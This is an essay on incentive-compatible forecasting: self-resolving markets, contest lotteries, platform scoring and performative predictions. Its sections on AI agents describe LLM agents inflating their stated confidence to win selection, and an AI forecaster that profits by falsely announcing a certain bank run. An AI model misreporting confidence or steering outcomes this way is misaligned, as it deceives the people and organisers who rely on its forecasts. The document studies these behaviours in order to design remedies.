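A forecaster who hides the article from the other team might publish it if she expected her judge to read it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market around this idea:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
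3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the probability from q₀ to q receives r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

This is Hanson's market scoring rule with a forecast in place of the outcome. If a forecaster moves the probability of war from 40% to 60% and the market ends at 80%, she receives 0.24. If it ends at 40%, she loses 0.08. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody after the first forecaster earns anything.

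The flat fee addresses lies meant to mislead the person who settles a forecaster's score. In an example from the paper, a forecaster believes 49% but could pretend to have evidence for 99%. If the person who settles her score comes next, knows almost nothing and believes her, she scores −0.055 for lying and −0.693 for honesty. If k forecasters come after her, each with their own evidence, the lie has less effect on her score.

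The paper gives a formula for how many later forecasters are enough. If each forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, 21 later forecasters keep the final forecast a forecaster expects within one percentage point of her true belief, whatever she reports. If the evidence points the right way only 60% of the time, 149 are needed.

The forecasters' evidence also has to be independent given the outcome, which is unlikely for 149 people who read the same newspapers and even less likely for 149 copies of a language model. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if this condition holds and everyone reasons perfectly from a shared prior. They did not test the market, but they call for others to do so.

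There is little other evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled on final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected it to settle on the real results, so their success provides little evidence about self-resolving markets. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) identifies the last trader's power as a concern. The random ending helps because an accomplice can't be sure of trading last, but a flat fee gives the last trader no reason to work hard.

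A forecaster who alone discovers new information still takes a risk by reporting it. Suppose the market forecast is a 90% chance that A becomes prime minister, and a forecaster finds a notice that A has withdrawn. If she reports 5% and the later forecasters believe her, she receives 1.99. If they ignore her and return to 90%, she loses 2.38. If she repeats the 90% and the forecast stays there, she neither gains nor loses, so she should report 5% only if she thinks there is more than a 54% chance that they will believe her.

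Letting her attach a text would help, because the others could then read the notice themselves. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market in which experts share their evidence in a chat, and a random draw weighted by the final price decides who wins. It argues that experts in such a market can settle into sharing honestly, but it doesn't test this. A trader who has already bet on A would profit from a false message that A is still in the race if nobody checks it before the market closes.

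## Prizes, selection and influence over the outcome

Under a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, a forecaster who wants the highest expected score does best by reporting honestly. But many forecasters want a prize, a job or a minister's attention, which a good score only helps them get. Some can also influence the event or how the organiser grades them. In either case, they may gain by lying even if the organiser uses the Brier score for every forecast.

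### Contests with one winner

Suppose two forecasters compete on whether country A's government will last a year, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first thinks the government has an 80% chance of lasting and expects her rival to say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the government falls, whereas saying 95% would make her the winner if it lasts.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Chance of the prize if the best score wins | Chance of the prize in a lottery |
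|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | −0.16 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | −0.18 | 80% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating worsens her expected score by about 0.02 but makes her four times as likely to win. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example and also describes the real case of Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. He modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

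Contests for free-text answers have the same problem. Suppose nine forecasters all name A as the next prime minister, and the organiser picks the winner at random from those who turn out to be right. A tenth forecaster thinks A has a 50% chance and B has a 30% chance. She has a 5% chance of winning the prize if she also names A, and a 30% chance if she names B.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can't always be strictly the best choice if a fixed rule picks the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one. Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score S between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

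1/n + (Sᵢ − the average score of the others)/n.

These chances add up to one. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she is most likely to win if she maximises her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. The last column of the table shows that exaggerating now makes her slightly less likely to win.

Honesty is the best choice in this lottery whatever the other forecasters report, and the most accurate forecaster has the best chance of winning. But with n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of a hundred wins at most 2% of the time. If there are many questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance then approaches 100% as the number of questions grows. The proof requires unrelated questions, however, which rules out asking about both a lost budget vote and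 the early election it might cause.

The lottery needs a score with upper and lower limits, so it can't use the log score. The repaired Brier rule for a named answer ranges from −1 to 1, so an organiser could rescale it and run the lottery on short free-text answers.

Exaggeration doesn't always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They reply that better ways of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

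### What forecasting platforms reward

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, showed that the score on the public platform Good Judgment Open was improper, even though it used Brier scores. This was because the platform averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open, and a question closed early if the event happened.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign within two weeks, and is sure that he will otherwise stay all year. If he resigns, her forecast for those two weeks is her whole record. If he stays, it counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. Her best report for the first two weeks is therefore

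0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%.

Dividing by the time the question was planned to be open, instead of the time it was actually open, makes the score proper. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and that its in-house platform for superforecasters used a proper score.

A platform can also distort which questions forecasters choose to answer. If it ranks people by their average Brier score, a forecaster who averages −0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. An honest 50% has an expected score of −0.25, which would lower her average. She therefore avoids the uncertain questions, where readers most need help.

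Adding up scores can have the opposite effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a complaint about Metaculus's old points system, which gave forecasters points on many questions even if they were as wrong as possible. Everyone agreed that the rule was proper, but it rewarded people for answering questions they had barely thought about. Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring everyone on every question and treating a blank as the crowd's median forecast.

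Prizes can also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanations. Nine of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on at most 21% of the questions they answered. One of the ten told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with prize money, because "it's better for me not to share". An organiser who wants explanations as well as forecasts could pay a group according to its joint score, which would encourage members to share what they know.

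Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities faced 30 rivals. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her forecasts. The gain from distorting a single forecast was much smaller in tournaments with more than about ten questions.

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its old points with two new scores, including the Peer score, which compares forecasters with each other. Its tournament rules, described in *introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*, divide the prize money among forecasters based on their total Peer scores. Metaculus expected far fewer cases in which one person takes more than 90% of the prize.

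Sharing the prize money weakens the incentive to gamble on first place but doesn't remove it. A prize can't be negative, so someone with a poor total has little to lose from a wild forecast. Witkowski and colleagues point out that dividing each person's score by everyone's total biases forecasts towards unlikely outcomes, because when one happens, most people score badly and each point is worth a larger share of the money.

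### AI agents that compete to be selected

Selection can encourage exaggeration even without prize money. When several AI agents work on a question, the program that coordinates them may use only the answers with the highest stated confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how this affects what the agents say.

The researchers used 200 web search questions, with six agents and two selection places per question. After each agent had given an answer and a confidence, they kept the answers and evidence fixed and asked for a final confidence under three conditions. In the first, they asked again with no added incentive. In the second, the agent benefited from being selected. In the third, it also received a Brier score for its confidence. The last column shows, among agents that started below the selection cutoff, the share that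 then stated a confidence above it.

| Condition | Change in average confidence | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 0 | 0% |
| Benefit from selection | +22 points | 95.8% |
| Benefit from selection and Brier score | +7 points | 51.6% |

The Brier score reduced the exaggeration but didn't stop it, because overstating a probability by 10 percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection. Giving the Brier score more weight removes the incentive for large exaggerations, but an agent just below the cutoff can still gain from a small one.

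The simplest remedy, which Boutilier proposed in 2011, is to deduct the value of being selected from the agent's payment. Selection is then worth nothing to the agent, so its only remaining incentive is the Brier score. Zhou and colleagues' version also charges a selected agent for the value of the answers it displaces, and pays the agent if its answer proves right. With either method, the organiser can check only a random sample of answers, including some that weren't selected, and scale up the payments to match.

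To test these remedies, the researchers gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each confidence they could state. With the ordinary Brier payment, 75.3% of the agents below the cutoff crossed it. That fell to 2.1% with the deduction and 0.8% with Zhou and colleagues' extended version. The simple deduction led to the same selection as the original confidences on 92.5% of questions, compared with 85.5% for the extended version. The researchers didn't test whether agents without the tool would also recognise that honesty had the highest expected payoff.

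Both remedies require the organiser to know what selection is worth. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 5% error in that value, the extended version produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time and the simple deduction about 15%. For a human analyst, selection might mean that a minister reads her reports, and nobody can measure exactly how much that is worth.

The experiment also fixed the answers before any payment was announced. If agents could also choose their answers, the simple deduction would leave them with the confidence-only rule, under which a nonsense answer at 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

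### Forecasts that change the event

Proper scoring rules assume that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but a published forecast easily can. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their own. If the AI announces the probability p, the actual probability of a bank run becomes

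f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so announcing any of these makes it the true probability. Such forecasts are called fixed points, and all three are honest. The table gives their expected Brier scores and those of two dishonest announcements.

| Announced probability | Actual probability after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
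| 10% | 10% | −0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.09 |
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

An honest forecast of p has an expected score of −p(1 − p), which is better the closer p is to 0 or 1. The AI therefore has an incentive to choose 10% or 90% over 60%, although all three are equally honest. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, but the difference between them matters a great deal to the bank's customers. The best expected score comes from announcing that a run is certain. This is a lie, because given the AI's information the probability would then be 94.6%, and it also does the most damage to the bank.

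Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best report between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as the organiser likes, provided there is a limit to how strongly the forecast affects the event. But under these rules, accuracy might be worth millions of dollars to a forecaster near a probability of two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty. Most free-text questions have at least three possible answers, so this approach isn't available for them.

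Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found rules that discourage manipulation, but in a model with yes-or-no forecasts and audits.

How the AI is trained can matter more than the scoring formula. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods lead to fixed points, where the forecast matches the probabilities that result from announcing it, because they adjust the forecast while treating the outcome probabilities as given. The AI's starting point determines which honest forecast it reaches. Training would no longer protect honesty if the AI compared possible forecasts by the score each would bring, or if developers kept whichever model scored best after its forecasts had influenced events.

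### Advisers who prefer predictable decisions

A forecast often affects events because somebody acts on it. An organiser can deal with this by asking forecasters what would happen under each possible decision, but a forecaster can then lie to influence the decision.

Suppose a prime minister wants to pass a budget and can choose between two plans. An adviser knows the first plan has a 50% chance of passing and the second 25%. The organiser scores only her forecast for the chosen plan, using the log score. If she is honest, the prime minister chooses the first plan and her expected score is −0.69. If she says the first plan has only a 20% chance, he chooses the second and her expected score is −0.56. She scores better by steering him to the worse plan because its result is easier to predict and the organiser never scores her false forecast for the first plan.

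*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for one adviser solves the problem if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the organiser doesn't have to decide in advance which are good. Another known solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen, but few prime ministers would accept a rule that could make them adopt a terrible plan.

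Hudson's remedy is to ask two advisers and give each her own score minus the other's. The prime minister believes the more favourable forecast for each plan, then picks the plan that looks best. The table shows what the first adviser expects if the second is honest.

| First adviser's report | Plan chosen | Her expected score minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | First | 0 |
| First plan has a 20% chance | First | −0.22 |
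| Second plan has a 60% chance | Second | −0.25 |

Steering him to a more predictable plan no longer helps an adviser, because that plan is easier for both advisers to forecast and the subtraction cancels the benefit. If both say the first plan has a 20% chance, he picks the second and each gets zero. But either adviser could instead tell the truth about the first plan, which would lead him to choose it. That adviser would gain 0.22, and the other would lose the same amount.

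Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best option and both advisers are honest about it, though they may still be wrong about the rejected options. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves this. The proofs assume that both advisers know the true probabilities. Human experts rarely do, but two copies of the same language model would at least have the same information.

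In experiments with eight made-up actions and outcomes, Hudson let models learn during training from their influence on the decision. With ordinary scoring, the models became better at predicting the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions fell after an early rise, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The competitive score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

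This method can score an adviser's report only if it gives probabilities for each option. If the options are too broad, the adviser can still influence the details. In Hudson's example, a professor is choosing a restaurant, and a forecaster could steer him towards a cheap dish by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal. To limit this influence, the organiser can ask about the cuisine first, then the restaurant and then the dish.

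### Separating advice from its grading

A free-text report can also influence its own grade. Suppose an adviser writes that the coalition will "face a crisis", and a language model reads her report before writing the account of the year's events that will be used to grade her. Her wording may lead the model to describe an ordinary quarrel as a crisis.

Even the Brier score then rewards lying. If a claim has a 50% chance of a "true" verdict, an honest adviser expects −0.25. If saying 60% also raises the chance of that verdict to 60%, she expects −0.24. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, uses this kind of example to argue that advice should affect the decision but not the answer key. The proposal, called settlement factorization, works as follows:

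1. A program turns each report into an official record of its claims, forecasts and evidence.
2. The decision-maker uses all these records.
3. For each adviser, the organiser establishes the result from sources other than her own report, such as hidden tests, audits or other advisers' evidence.
4. A payment rule compares her record with that result.
5. The organiser publishes an explanation based on the decision and its sources, which has no effect on the payments.

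For the coalition forecast, the model would write its account of the year without seeing her report. A separate step would then compare the two.

Complete separation is difficult, since other sources may repeat what she wrote. Della Penna measures the remaining leakage, ε, by how far the actual grading can differ from independent grading, expressed as the largest difference in the probability of any set of results. If L is the gap between the highest and lowest payments, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty over any lie by at most 2Lε. Write m for the smallest advantage that honesty has over any lie under independent grading, and D for the most she could gain elsewhere by influencing the decision. She will then be honest if

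m > D + 2Lε.

For example, if payments range from 0 to 1, m is 0.10 and D is 0.02, the leakage must be below 0.04. If the leakage is 0.06, the organiser can restore the incentive to be honest by using fully independent grading in a random sample of slightly more than a third of cases. Higher payments can outweigh the forecaster's interest in the decision, but they can't offset leakage, because doubling every payment doubles both m and L.

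Della Penna proves that the factor of 2 can't be improved in general. Half of it comes from reports that change the grade, and half from a bias in the grader that an adviser can exploit, such as a judge's known tastes.

The condition is hard to meet when advisers can state any probability. Under the Brier score, misreporting by one percentage point worsens the expected score by only 0.0001, so m is close to zero. The theorem can then rule out only larger lies. If payments are between 0 and 1, advisers have no interest in the decision and the leakage is 0.005, it rules out lies of more than 10 percentage points.

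An organiser can test for leakage by replacing an adviser's report with a randomly drawn substitute, keeping the decision and other evidence fixed, and checking how the grades change. Della Penna proves that the leakage measured this way is at most twice the leakage measured against the best independent comparison. Tests on a sample of grades can reveal leakage but can't prove that it is very small. To guarantee that, the organiser can add carefully chosen noise to the grading, but this makes the grades less informative.

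The results are all theoretical, and they assume that independent grading would reward honesty. A grader that has never seen the report can still be wrong about what happened. If the decision determines which outcome anyone can observe, as with the two budget plans, the organiser also needs a remedy such as Hudson's. The separation also fails if an adviser submits reports under several names, because her other reports can then affect her grade.
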